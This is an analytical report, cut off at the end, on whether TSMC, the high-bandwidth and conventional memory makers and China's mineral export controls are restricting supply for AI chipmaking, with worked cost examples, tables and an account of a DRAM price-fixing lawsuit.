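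Thompson thinks TSMC's caution is rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs come from its plant and stay the same when orders fall. Suppose TSMC sells $100 of wafers that cost $34 to make, and spends another $8 on research and overheads. If a slump halved its sales volume and forced it to cut prices by 20 per cent, revenue would fall to $40 while costs stayed at $42. At today's margins, only a slump about that deep would cause a loss, but each new fab adds to the fixed costs. In January Wei said he was "very nervous" about the budget and that careless spending would be "a big disaster".

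By avoiding the risk of building too much capacity, TSMC passes the risk of a chip shortage to its customers. TSMC pays for the idle fabs if it overbuilds, but in a shortage it loses some wafer sales while the cloud companies lose all the AI revenue the missing chips would have earned. The cloud companies' loss is harder to see, because no company goes bankrupt for lack of chips.

An example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the capacity to make one more wafer costs $10,000, and TSMC earns $20,000 above running costs if it sells the wafer. Building is worthwhile for TSMC when

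chance of selling the wafer > cost of the capacity ÷ earnings if it sells

which here means a chance above 50 per cent. If customers would earn another $80,000 from the chips on that wafer, TSMC and its customers together would gain from building whenever the chance was above 10 per cent. Any capacity with a chance between 10 and 50 per cent goes unbuilt, although TSMC isn't trying to keep prices up.

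Customers could change this by promising to pay for capacity they don't use. In the example, a promise of about $8,900 for each unsold wafer would persuade TSMC to build down to the 10 per cent level. Thompson recommends competition instead. TSMC has already declined the risk of building more, but it would build more if it feared losing customers to a rival, and the rival's fabs would add to the total.

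When Thompson's essay came out, TSMC's budget for 2026 implied a 32 per cent increase over the previous year's $41 billion. The present budget implies an increase of about 51 per cent. Zhang reports in Wallstreetcn (2026) that analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect $75 billion on average for 2027, and that UBS expects $90 billion. Most of the resulting capacity will arrive in 2028 or later, so Thompson's complaint is strongest for the chips that customers can buy before then.

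### Would a price-taking firm build more?

By the earlier test, TSMC is restricting supply if a firm that ignored its own effect on prices would build more capacity in its place. Some evidence suggests such a firm would.

TSMC's operating profit for 2026 should come to about $103 billion, slightly more than the $101 billion it spent on plant and equipment in the previous three years combined. Some of that profit comes from older fabs it has already paid off, so a new one would earn less. TSMC can afford to build more fabs. It ended September with $126 billion in cash and securities, and its third-quarter capital spending was less than half of its operating cash flow.

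TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that revenue would keep growing faster than capital spending "if we do our job right". A price-taking firm would have no reason to care about the ratio of revenue to capital spending, only about whether its next fab would be profitable. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9 per cent a year, according to figures from the October call reported by Park in inews24 (2026).

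A glut would also hurt TSMC more than a newcomer, because it would lower the prices of TSMC's existing output. In the earlier example, building a $20 billion fab now has an expected gain of $2.4 billion, given a 60 per cent chance that the boom lasts. If the extra output lowered all of TSMC's prices by 1 per cent for three years in a slump, TSMC would lose about $5.3 billion on sales of $176 billion a year. With a 40 per cent chance of a slump, the expected loss is $2.1 billion, which nearly cancels TSMC's gain from a fab that a newcomer would still build.

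TSMC's prices are the best evidence against the idea that it holds back output to charge more, because it has left them so low that customers queue. While the queue lasts, TSMC could sell the wafers from an additional fab at the agreed price and increase its revenue, so it gains almost nothing from the shortage itself.

TSMC's recent building does not look like an attempt to restrict supply either. The company used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached its target, but it has dropped that practice for 3-nanometre chips. It is adding 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and in October it announced another in Taiwan. It is also converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips, and it plans to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. It has nearly 20 plants under construction worldwide.

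Wei has welcomed a rival packaging method from Intel. A company that controlled both wafer production and packaging and wanted to keep accelerators scarce would have no reason to do so. But welcoming Intel's method also serves TSMC's interests, because wafers are most of its business and it sells more of them when another company relieves the packaging bottleneck.

TSMC also has good reason to discount its customers' forecasts. "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," Wei said in July. If three chip designers each expect to win half of the same orders, their forecasts add up to 150 per cent of what data centres will buy. TSMC therefore asks the cloud companies directly about demand, and it has sent teams to check the progress of American data centres and their power supply. Demand still exceeded supply after those checks. TSMC may not be able to expand much faster, because it foresaw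 no bottlenecks in July but described the supply of chipmaking tools as tight in October.

Today's shortage comes mostly from decisions in 2023 and 2024, when TSMC, like ASML, underestimated AI demand. Because TSMC faced weak competition, the mistake cost it little. In April Wei said that TSMC planned capacity for its customers, not in response to competitors, but in July he told analysts that it considered the competition every time. TSMC probably still builds somewhat less than a price-taking firm would, because it has more to lose from a glut. There is no sign that it has left leading-edge lines idle or turned down a profitable expansion to raise its prices.

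### Who gets the wafers

When demand exceeds supply at TSMC's prices, the company has to allocate its capacity in some other way. It does most of this years in advance. Chip designers tell TSMC which process their next products will use, and it plans capacity around those products. By the end of 2025, customers had booked all of its 2-nanometre capacity for 2026, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC to raise prices for 2nm process, demand soars with AI growth* (2025).

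Customers can also secure capacity by committing money early. TSMC accepted advance payments during the chip shortage of 2021. Nvidia commits to buying components long before it sells the accelerators that use them, and at the end of October 2025 its commitments to all its suppliers totaled about $50 billion. A start-up has little to offer in comparison if it cannot predict its sales three years ahead or cover the loss from a wrong forecast.

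Wei says TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers", but it does have to choose a mix of products. He said in July that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers so that the numbers of accelerators and ordinary processors stayed in balance. Revenue from high-performance chips, which include AI accelerators, grew by about 45 per cent between the first and third quarters, while revenue from phone chips grew by about 5 per cent. Weak demand for phones explains some of this difference, so the difference doesn't prove that TSMC favoured AI customers.

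Analysts cited by TrendForce expect Nvidia to overtake Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2026, with about $33 billion of purchases. They estimate that this would be 22 per cent of TSMC's revenue, though it would be closer to 19 per cent on TSMC's latest forecast. A buyer that large could normally demand a discount, but its threat to leave is weak during a shortage because TSMC could sell the same wafers to other chip designers.

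Nvidia benefits from TSMC's moderate prices. When TSMC charges less for a wafer than chip designers would pay, the designer that gets the wafer keeps the difference, and Nvidia's gross margin of about 71 per cent is even higher than TSMC's. Designers therefore have a reason to stay with TSMC to protect their place in the queue. Moving orders to another foundry might save a few per cent, but the designer could lose more than that if TSMC then supplied it with fewer wafers.

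### Other places to go

A chip designer needs about five years to change foundries, because it has to learn the new process, make test chips and wait for capacity. Wei contrasts this with buying milk, which a shopper can get at another store.

Some companies are trying anyway:

- **Samsung.** Tesla signed a contract worth about $16.5 billion in 2025 for Samsung to make its AI chips in Texas. Samsung also makes Nvidia's LPU, a chip that runs trained models, whose design came to Nvidia with another company's technology. Wei says TSMC is already working with its customer on the next generation of that chip.
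- **Intel.** The US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in 2025, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion. Customers have shown more interest in Intel's packaging than in its wafers, and packaging is the easier step to move, because a designer can have TSMC make the processor and Intel package it.
- **Rapidus.** This Japanese company, which has large state subsidies, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027. It has never made chips in volume.
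- **Terafab.** Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was discussing how it might use the Texas plant that Tesla and SpaceX are planning, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*, but insisted that TSMC would have to run it.

If TSMC did run Terafab, Musk's companies might get chips sooner, but TSMC's customers would have one potential rival fewer.

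Every large chip designer would benefit from a second strong foundry, since TSMC would then have to compete on price and build faster. But the first to shift orders to it would risk late or faulty chips, while the others would benefit without that risk. It makes sense for each designer to wait, which may be why governments have paid for so much of the effort to create one.

### Taiwan's hold on TSMC

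Most of TSMC's leading-edge fabs are in Taiwan, so the Taiwanese government is a chokepoint holder too. It can block large investments abroad, and it has long expected the company to keep its newest process at home. Its "N-1" rule required fabs abroad to be at least one generation behind the best in Taiwan. In late 2025, officials described a stricter "N-2" rule with a two-generation gap.

TSMC has its own reason to start new processes in Taiwan, because production engineers need to work beside the researchers who developed them. Taiwan's N-2 rule may therefore not have changed the company's plans much so far. TSMC began 2-nanometre production in Taiwan at the end of 2025, while its second Arizona fab will start on 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027. The rule could matter more for the 2-nanometre fabs that TSMC has since promised to build in Arizona. The next generation, A14,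 should enter production in 2028. If officials treat A16 as a separate generation from 2 nanometres, Arizona could make 2-nanometre chips from then. If they follow TSMC in counting A16 as part of the 2-nanometre family, Arizona would have to wait longer.

The government also has a military reason to keep the fabs. According to the "silicon shield" argument, which the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book, the world depends so much on Taiwanese chips that China would hesitate to attack, and the United States would be more likely to help if it did. The argument applies more strongly to the United States than to China, because US export controls have cut Chinese companies off from TSMC's best AI processes. Thompson argues that China would have more reason to destroy TSMC if the company's fabs gave only the United States a decisive advantage in AI, and therefore wants Chinese companies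 to be able to buy from TSMC.

American officials want to depend less on Taiwan for chips. In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the United States make half the chips it needs, and Taiwan's negotiators rejected the idea. A trade agreement in January 2026 lowered US tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent in return for a promise that Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion. It also let chipmakers that build in the United States import more chips tariff-free.

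TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion and is considering sites in Texas, partly because of tariffs and partly because American customers want the fabs. Moving production abroad reduces gross margin, and a loss of 3 to 4 points on this year's sales would cost $5 billion to $7 billion a year. Most of the expansion is staying in Taiwan, where TSMC plans 13 new leading-edge and packaging plants, compared with five or six abroad.

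## Are memory makers holding back supply?

Memory makers raise their prices much further in a shortage than TSMC does, so they have more to gain from one. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), cut production during a slump in late 2022 and early 2023, and ordinary memory has since become extremely expensive. In 2026 they have sold nearly everything they can make and are building new plants. A group of American buyers is suing them, alleging that they agreed to keep ordinary memory scarce, and in November a judge let the case go ahead.

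### Two products from one wafer

Memory makers cut HBM and conventional DRAM from the same kind of wafer, and can convert production lines from one to the other. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, the current generation of conventional DRAM. HBM chips need extra room for the vertical connections that run through the stack, and makers lose some good chips during stacking. Micron expects the difference to widen with every generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

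Samsung executive Kim Taewoo expects HBM to take nearly 30 per cent of the industry's DRAM wafers in 2027, up from about 20 per cent now, Bu reports in Wallstreetcn. If the total number of wafers stayed the same, conventional DRAM's share would fall from 80 per cent to 70 per cent, reducing its supply by an eighth. The wafers moved to HBM would produce only a third as many gigabytes as before, so the industry's total memory output would fall by about 8 per cent. Makers would need 14 per cent more wafers in total to keep the supply of conventional DRAM constant.

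A company maximizing profit compares what each product earns per unit of wafer area. Suppose a gigabyte of HBM costs $6 to make and sells for $15, while a gigabyte of DDR5 costs $2 to make.

| | HBM | DDR5 at $4 | DDR5 at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per gigabyte | $9 | $2 | $10 |
| Gigabytes from the same area | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Profit from that area | $9 | $6 | $30 |

HBM is the better product when DDR5 sells for $4 and much the worse one when DDR5 sells for $12. The HBM price at which the maker earns the same from both is

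HBM price = HBM cost + 3 × (DDR5 price − DDR5 cost)

Each $1 increase in the price of DDR5 therefore raises the required price of HBM by $3. When DDR5 sells for $12, HBM must sell for $36.

Something like this happened in 2026. In October 2025, HBM was still SK Hynix's more profitable product, though the gap was closing, according to Alpha Spread's summary of the company's investor call. By then SK Hynix had settled its 2026 HBM supply with its main customers, according to *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (The Korea Times, 2025). Conventional DRAM then became far more expensive, while HBM deliveries continued on terms agreed earlier. By June 2026, Korean press reports described SK Hynix as converting its lines to HBM4, the newest generation, more slowly and shifting capacity to conventional DRAM (Chiang, 2026). In July, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize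 DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies were putting their flexible capacity into server DDR5 while still delivering the HBM they had promised.

AI companies are now paying to win that capacity back. TrendForce forecasts that the average HBM price will rise 121 per cent in 2027, which would take the price in the example from $15 to about $33. SK Hynix has agreed its 2027 prices and volumes, and its finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said the new terms would considerably narrow the profit gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, Park reports in inews24. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said much the same in September. Since a higher HBM price narrows the gap, ordinary DRAM must have been more profitable.

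A maker that produces less HBM because DDR5 is more profitable is not restricting the supply of memory as a whole, although AI developers get fewer accelerators. Part of the price of HBM compensates the maker for the DDR5 it could have sold instead. AI data centres also need a lot of DDR5 for their servers. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a projection that data centres will use roughly 70 per cent of the world's memory output in 2026.

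### How short is memory?

The plaintiffs in the American case say that DRAM prices rose 697 per cent over 18 months, to almost eight times their earlier level. The makers' results for the summer of 2026 are consistent with a rise on that scale.

| | Revenue | Change on a year earlier | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, July to September | 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion) | +328% | 80% operating |
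| Micron, quarter to 3 September | $54.2 billion | +379% | 87% gross |

SK Hynix's revenue grew by about 80 trillion won in a year while its operating costs grew by only about 8 trillion, so most of the new revenue came from higher prices and not from selling more memory.

A proportionally smaller shortfall in supply can raise the price eightfold. If the elasticity of demand is 0.3, supply is a little over half of what buyers would have bought at the old price. If it is 0.1, supply is about four fifths of that amount. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity for memory, but demand is probably very inelastic in the short run, because a phone or a server is useless without memory.

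In October 2025 SK Hynix said only that HBM would still be tight in 2027. A year later it forecast that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030, because the newest production processes are difficult and fabs take a long time to build. Dong reports in Wallstreetcn that SK Hynix also said customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. That ratio may overstate the shortage, because a customer worried about supply can ask all three makers for the same memory. The forecast also benefits SK Hynix, since customers who expect a shortage through 2030 are more willing to sign long contracts.

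Some customers are already using less memory in each HBM stack. One, reportedly Nvidia, is moving from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of 8. The same number of chips then makes 50 per cent more stacks, so the customer can build more accelerators. Higher-capacity chips in the next generation will make up much of the lost capacity per stack.

### Who gains from a new plant?

Unlike TSMC, which sells at agreed prices, a memory maker that sells at the market price earns less on its existing output when it expands. Suppose a company has a third of the market, the elasticity of demand is 0.3 and the company increases its output by 10 per cent. Market supply rises by 3.3 per cent and the price falls by about 10 per cent. The company's revenue drops by 1.4 per cent, before it pays for the extra production.

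On those numbers, a memory maker that expects its rivals to keep their output unchanged is better off not expanding, so it might be slow to expand even without any agreement with them. But it cannot count on its rivals keeping output unchanged for long. If the other two expand and it doesn't, the price falls anyway and it loses market share. Demand also becomes more elastic over a few years, as customers redesign their products.

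Long-term agreements reduce this incentive to hold back. SK Hynix has signed them with 14 major customers, including the large cloud companies, for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The agreements typically run for five years, and the price follows the market within a range agreed with each customer (Evertiq, 2026). Customers also pay deposits. Including orders still under negotiation, the company considers its DRAM and HBM output effectively sold until 2029 (Kwon and Park, inews24, 2026).

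Micron's agreements are stricter, because customers must pay for the agreed volume whether or not they want the chips ("take-or-pay"). The first 16 run from 2026 to 2030 and set a maximum and a minimum price, with the maximum roughly equal to the market price in the second quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By September Micron had 26 agreements worth about $150 billion, which customers had backed with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, Bao reports in Wallstreetcn. Customers had committed to buy more than 75 per cent of Micron's output for 2027.

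To see the effect, suppose the company in the example had sold half of its existing output at a fixed price.

| | Revenue before | Revenue after making 10% more |
|---|---|---|
| Everything sold at the market price | 100 | 98.6 |
| Half of the original output sold at a fixed price | 100 | 103.8 |

The extra output now brings in more money because the lower price affects only the other half. The real agreements protect the makers less than this, since SK Hynix's prices can move within a range. Micron's price stays at the maximum as long as the market price is above it, so a slightly lower market price doesn't reduce its revenue from those sales.

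The agreements also move part of the risk of a slump to the customers, so a refusal to expand would be most suspicious under them. Micron, however, plans to spend about $25 billion on plant and equipment in the six months from September 2026 and more in the following six, with most of the increase going into new buildings. Spending in the first six months would average about $12.5 billion a quarter, compared with about $11 billion implied by its cash flow in the previous quarter. Its finance chief, Mark Murphy, said that the agreements gave the company enough certainty to do this.

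Neither company is limited by money. Micron had $33 billion left in that quarter after paying for its plant and equipment, enough to build at least one new memory fab, which costs $15 billion to $20 billion according to CSIS. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026 and to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders, although *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) attributes much of the payout to one-off gains on its stake in Kioxia, another memory company.

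SK Hynix's building plans could reflect either ordinary caution or an effort to restrict supply. It is bringing forward construction of the outer shells of its new fabs, but it will open the cleanrooms inside them in phases and install tools only as demand requires. A shell is cheap compared with the tools, and having one ready saves time if demand keeps growing, so a cautious company without market power might do the same. But the plan also lets SK Hynix stop adding supply as soon as prices weaken, and use the empty shells to warn competitors that it could expand quickly. With half of its output sold in advance, it has less reason to be cautious than it did in 2023. Leaving cleanrooms empty later, while customers offered to pay for them, would be strong evidence of restriction.

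### The price-fixing case

Seventeen consumers and small businesses from five US states sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron on 25 June 2026 in the federal court for Northern California (*Garciaguirre v. Samsung*). The plaintiffs bought memory indirectly, through shops or inside other products, and want to represent everyone who did the same. They accuse the companies of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade, and similar laws in their own states.

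The plaintiffs allege that the three companies, which earned more than 91 per cent of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, began cutting production together in late 2022. They then moved capacity to HBM, and between April and June 2025 all three announced plans to wind down mainstream production of DDR4, the generation before DDR5. Prices rose by 697 per cent, yet none of the companies meaningfully expanded its capacity for conventional DRAM.

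Tacit collusion, in which rivals restrain supply without an agreement, is legal. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement must therefore point to "plus factors", additional facts that suggest there was one. If defendants ask for a case to be dismissed at the start, the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether those allegations make an agreement plausible.

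On 14 November, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case. The table is based on the account of the ruling in LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026).

| Allegation | Judge Wise's view |
|---|---|
| Production cuts in late 2022 and early 2023 | Parallel conduct, although Samsung announced its cut about four and a half months after the others |
| The shift of capacity to HBM | Parallel conduct, but not enough alone, because HBM was more profitable when the shift began |
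| Long contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused them to large buyers of conventional DRAM | Suggests an agreement |
| Micron's decision to close Crucial, its consumer brand | Suggests an agreement |
| Samsung's and Micron's delays to new DRAM plants | Suggests an agreement |
| Decisions by all three, in one quarter, to stop making DDR4 | Suggests an agreement |
| Near-identical questions that all three put to customers from January 2026 | Strongly suggests an agreement |
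| The end of DDR3, an even older generation | Set aside, because Micron kept making it |
| Public statements to investors | No help to the plaintiffs |
| Meetings at industry conferences | Not relied on |
| The small number of sellers | Neutral |

The judge wrote that the HBM contracts, the closure of Crucial and the failure to expand despite record prices seemed to be steps "no reasonable firm would make without a prior agreement". She was applying the standard for this early stage of the case and has not found that any of the allegations is true. The companies' formal answers are due on 7 December 2026, and the first case management conference is set for 12 January 2027.

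The allegations differ in how much they show about supply. Micron's closure of Crucial changed who could buy its memory, but the company could sell the same chips to other customers. Refusing long contracts in a rising market can make sense for a seller acting alone, because a long contract would lock in a price that will soon look low. If the reported refusals did happen, they didn't last. SK Hynix now has long contracts for more than half of its capacity, and Micron's first 16 agreements included nine with smaller automotive suppliers.

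Judge Wise found the customer questions suspicious partly because they began years after the AI boom. But conventional memory became very scarce only in late 2025, when SK Hynix reported that it had sold nearly all of its 2026 output. A supplier in that position has good reason to check whether its customers need what they order, and TSMC makes similar checks on its customers. That would explain why all three companies asked questions in January 2026, but not why the questions were nearly the same. The companies may have copied the questions from each other through shared customers or exchanged them directly. Internal documents could settle this if the case gets that far.

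The delays to new plants matter most for total supply. They are also the hardest to judge, because a company that had just been through a slump would have delayed them even if it weren't trying to hold back supply.

### Earlier cases

Memory makers have fixed prices before. The US Department of Justice found that several of them had agreed on the prices they charged large computer makers between 1999 and 2002. Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty and paid about $730 million in total fines. Micron avoided a fine by cooperating under the department's leniency programme. In 2010 the European Commission fined memory makers a further €331 million for similar conduct.

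The next major suit, brought by the law firm Hagens Berman in 2018, accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of limiting supply growth together in 2016 and 2017, when DRAM prices roughly doubled. A district court dismissed the case in 2020, before the plaintiffs had seen the companies' internal documents, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. Tom's Hardware quotes the appeals court's view that the conduct was "more likely explained by lawful, unchoreographed free-market behavior".

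In September 2026 the companies argued that the new case repeated the old one, according to MLex (2026). Judge Wise disagreed because the new plaintiffs could cite more, especially the delayed plants, the end of DDR4 and the customer questions.

The convictions are weak evidence about the present. A cartel member helped prosecutors then, and nobody has publicly come forward this time. There were also more sellers in 1999, so the makers had more need to talk. Three large sellers can rely on tacit collusion instead, which can raise prices almost as much. The plaintiffs could therefore lose their case even if the companies did restrict supply.

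### What each company might have done alone

The simplest innocent explanation for the shortage is that memory makers cut back during the slump that preceded it. Demand for phones and computers fell sharply after the pandemic, and memory prices collapsed. SK Hynix made an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion. Companies losing that much money cut production and postpone new fabs whether or not their competitors do. Since a memory fab takes several years to build, the fabs that Samsung and Micron postponed then would have started production around the time the shortage began.

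HBM explains much of what came next. It was more profitable than conventional DRAM until at least October 2025, and each gigabyte used three times as much wafer area. That month, SK Hynix told investors that memory makers' preference for HBM was limiting the supply of general-purpose memory. Speakers on Micron's June 2026 investor call cited smaller output gains from new production processes, HBM's heavy use of wafers and the need to build on new sites as reasons for tight supply (Micron).

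These reasons explain the cuts of 2022 and 2023, the delayed plants and the move to HBM well. The makers' failure to expand conventional capacity during an 18-month price rise is also unsurprising, because a new fab takes longer than that to build.

All three companies gave up DDR4 within a single quarter while many customers still needed it, which is harder to explain. Each company could earn more by using those wafers for newer products, and Chinese producers were selling more DDR4, but neither reason explains why the decisions came so close together. Judge Wise gave the fear of Chinese competition no weight because the plaintiffs' complaint did not mention it, and a judge at this stage looks mainly at the complaint. The companies can present evidence for it later.

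### New capacity

Memory makers are expanding in late 2026 in a way they would not if they were holding back supply. SK Hynix expects to ship about 25 per cent more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third. Its M15X fab in Cheongju should reach full capacity by the end of the year, and the first fab in its much larger Yongin complex should begin full operation in 2027. The company spent about 30 trillion won on capacity in 2025 and is spending at least 40 trillion in 2026, and its spending will rise significantly again in 2027. Bu cites industry estimates that Samsung's HBM production will grow from about 180,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 250,000 in 2027.

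Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. Mehrotra said that Micron could not see when supply would catch up with demand, even with the new cleanrooms planned across the industry. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' growing doubts, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were just over 50 per cent below their mid-year peak, despite its record profits. Investors who believed that three companies could keep memory scarce until 2030 would probably have valued those companies more highly, though part of the fall came from fears that AI spending would slow.

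Memory prices can fall as quickly as they rise. With a demand elasticity of 0.3, supply 10 per cent below what buyers want at the current price raises that price by about 42 per cent, while supply 10 per cent above it lowers the price by about 27 per cent. Each maker plans its expansion without knowing the others' plans. If each of the three builds to raise its market share from 30 to 35 per cent by 2028, together they will add capacity equal to 15 points of market share that they could fill only by winning rivals' customers. Long-term agreements make such overbuilding less likely, because the makers can see more of their future orders before they build, and this keeps prices higher than in earlier cycles.

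CXMT, a Chinese state-backed company founded in 2016, is the main entrant. It has only 10 per cent of the DRAM market, so it loses much less than Samsung does when its own expansion lowers the price. The Chinese government also wants domestic memory for reasons other than profit, so CXMT has little reason to cooperate in keeping supply tight. If it doubled its output and nobody else changed theirs, world supply would grow by about 10 per cent, which would lower the price by roughly 27 per cent on the same assumption.

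CXMT is a weaker competitor in HBM. It cannot buy ASML's EUV machines, and American export controls limit its access to other advanced tools. It could still ease the HBM shortage indirectly. When customers buy ordinary DRAM from CXMT, the other three makers need to produce less of it and can use the freed wafers for HBM if it pays better. The size of this effect depends on whether buyers outside China will use Chinese memory and whether their governments let them.

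## What have China's mineral controls done to chipmaking?

China's mineral controls have left some companies that supply chipmakers short of materials, but no chipmaker appears to have stopped production as a result. Since 2023, China has required export licences for gallium, germanium, tungsten and seven rare earths, and for eleven months it banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States. Several of these minerals now cost many times more outside China than inside it.

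### What chipmakers need the minerals for

Data centres use gallium compounds in lasers that send data through optical cables and in power chips that convert electricity efficiently. Germanium goes into the glass core of those cables. Argus Media's *AI-Driven Demand Surge for Minor Metals* lists both among the metals that data centres are increasing demand for.

Yttrium, a rare earth, protects the machines that etch chips. They carve patterns into a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also wears away the machines' own parts. Particles that break off can land on the wafer and ruin chips, so toolmakers coat the exposed parts with yttrium compounds. Wang Runlian (2026), in the Chinese outlet Guancha, notes that yttrium also goes into heat-resistant coatings for turbine blades in jet engines and in the gas turbines that generate electricity.

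Two other rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot. Rare-earth magnets are used in electric cars and wind turbines, and they also move wafers inside chipmaking tools.

Chip factories use tungsten hexafluoride gas to deposit tungsten, which fills the tiny vertical holes that connect a chip's layers. Demand for AI chips made the gas scarce in 2026, according to *AI specialty gas tightness drives China's best-performing A-Share in H1* (Cao, 2026). China produces about 79 per cent of the world's tungsten.

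### The controls since 2023

| Date | What China did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Required licences to export gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Banned exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to the US military | In force |
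| February 2025 | Required licences for tungsten, indium and three other metals | In force |
| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Extended licensing to more rare earths and to some goods made abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan | In force |

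The October 2025 rules went furthest. They covered foreign products containing magnets with as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths, as well as products made with Chinese rare-earth technology, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China tightens rare earths export controls ahead of US trade talks*. Officials would have decided case by case whether to allow exports used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, a category that includes every leading AI accelerator.

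China paused those rules for a year after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. The pause was due to end on 10 November 2026, but the day before, China extended it by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Two weeks later, it did the same with its pause of the gallium and germanium sales ban (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The end of the original truce brought no new restrictions, but buyers now have weeks of certainty instead of a year.

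China never suspended the April 2025 controls, which cause most of today's shortages. Mining Weekly's *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) reports that Beijing says it approves eligible requests, but Reuters' *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage* (2026) attributes shortages in the United States to China deliberately slowing its processing of licences.

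### Two prices for one metal

In November 2026, yttrium oxide sold for about $1,150 a kilogram in Europe and about $9 in China. Guancha, citing Bloomberg and Argus, gives the ratio between European and Chinese prices for this and three other metals.

| Metal | Price abroad as a multiple of the Chinese price |
|---|---|
| Yttrium (Europe) | about 125 |
| Dysprosium | about 20 |
| Gallium | about 12 |
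| Terbium | about 8 |

Yttrium oxide sells for $9 in China and $1,150 abroad. A worldwide shortage would raise the price in China too, and if exporters were free to sell, they would buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one until the gap had almost closed. The gap is therefore direct evidence of a restriction. This kind of evidence is not available for high-bandwidth memory or EUV machines.

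Almost all of the yttrium price gap comes from a rise in prices abroad. According to Wu (2026), in Yam News, the European price in September was 174 times its level at the end of 2024, which implies a starting price of about $6. Few sales happen at such prices, so quoted prices can mislead, but Japanese customs figures show that buyers do pay them. Japan's average import price for yttrium oxide in September was 64 times what it was a year earlier.

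China's exports of yttrium products to the United States also fell, from 333 tonnes in the eight months before the April 2025 controls to 17 tonnes in the eight months after (Taipei Times (2026)). Shipments have been erratic since. About 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide went to the United States in March 2026 and none in May or June, before some supply resumed in July.

China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Japan's total imports fell by about 70 per cent, to 294 tonnes, so other countries must have roughly tripled their sales to Japan, from about 90 tonnes to about 280. Much of that extra yttrium probably came from China originally, because Japan's new suppliers included South Korea and the United States, which refine little yttrium themselves. Ramón Barúa, chief executive of the mining company Aclara,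 thinks the yttrium now on sale abroad is mostly stock that left China before the controls. Such sales will end when the stock runs out, and the stock is hard to replenish because some Chinese suppliers with licences still hesitate to ship in case a customer resells to a restricted user.

China has restricted finished magnets less severely than dysprosium, a raw material used to make them. It sent 512 tonnes of magnets to the United States in August 2026, 13 per cent less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). By May, Japan, the largest magnet producer outside China, had received only 4 per cent of its earlier volumes of dysprosium (*China's grip on rare earths remains tight amid Xi-Trump showdown*).

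### Who stopped production

The controls forced car factories in the United States and Europe to close temporarily, according to S&P Global's *FACTBOX* (2026). In the chip industry, the damage has so far been limited to suppliers. Two North American coating companies told Reuters in February that they had paused some production because they were short of yttrium. One kept its remaining stock for large customers such as engine makers and turned away smaller and foreign ones. The other ran out and stopped selling some products.

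The Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku makes protective coating materials for chipmaking machines. It opened a sales office in Shenyang in April, planning to buy yttrium in China, process it in Fukuoka and sell the result to Chinese toolmakers. By August its president said it had no material to spare for export to China and might close the office. China's mineral controls were therefore cutting off a supplier to its own chip industry.

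Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, says its production has not suffered. This is weak reassurance, because a yttrium shortage could take many months to reach a chip factory. Several companies stand between a yttrium trader and the factory, and each holds some stock.

### Dear minerals and missing minerals

Akimitsu's point that losing a mineral is worse than paying more for it holds only where the mineral is a small share of the product's cost. The product's cost rises by that share times the rise in the mineral's price, so a twelvefold price raises it by 11 times the share.

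| Mineral's share of the product's cost | Rise in cost if the price goes up 12-fold | Rise in cost if it goes up 125-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.24% |
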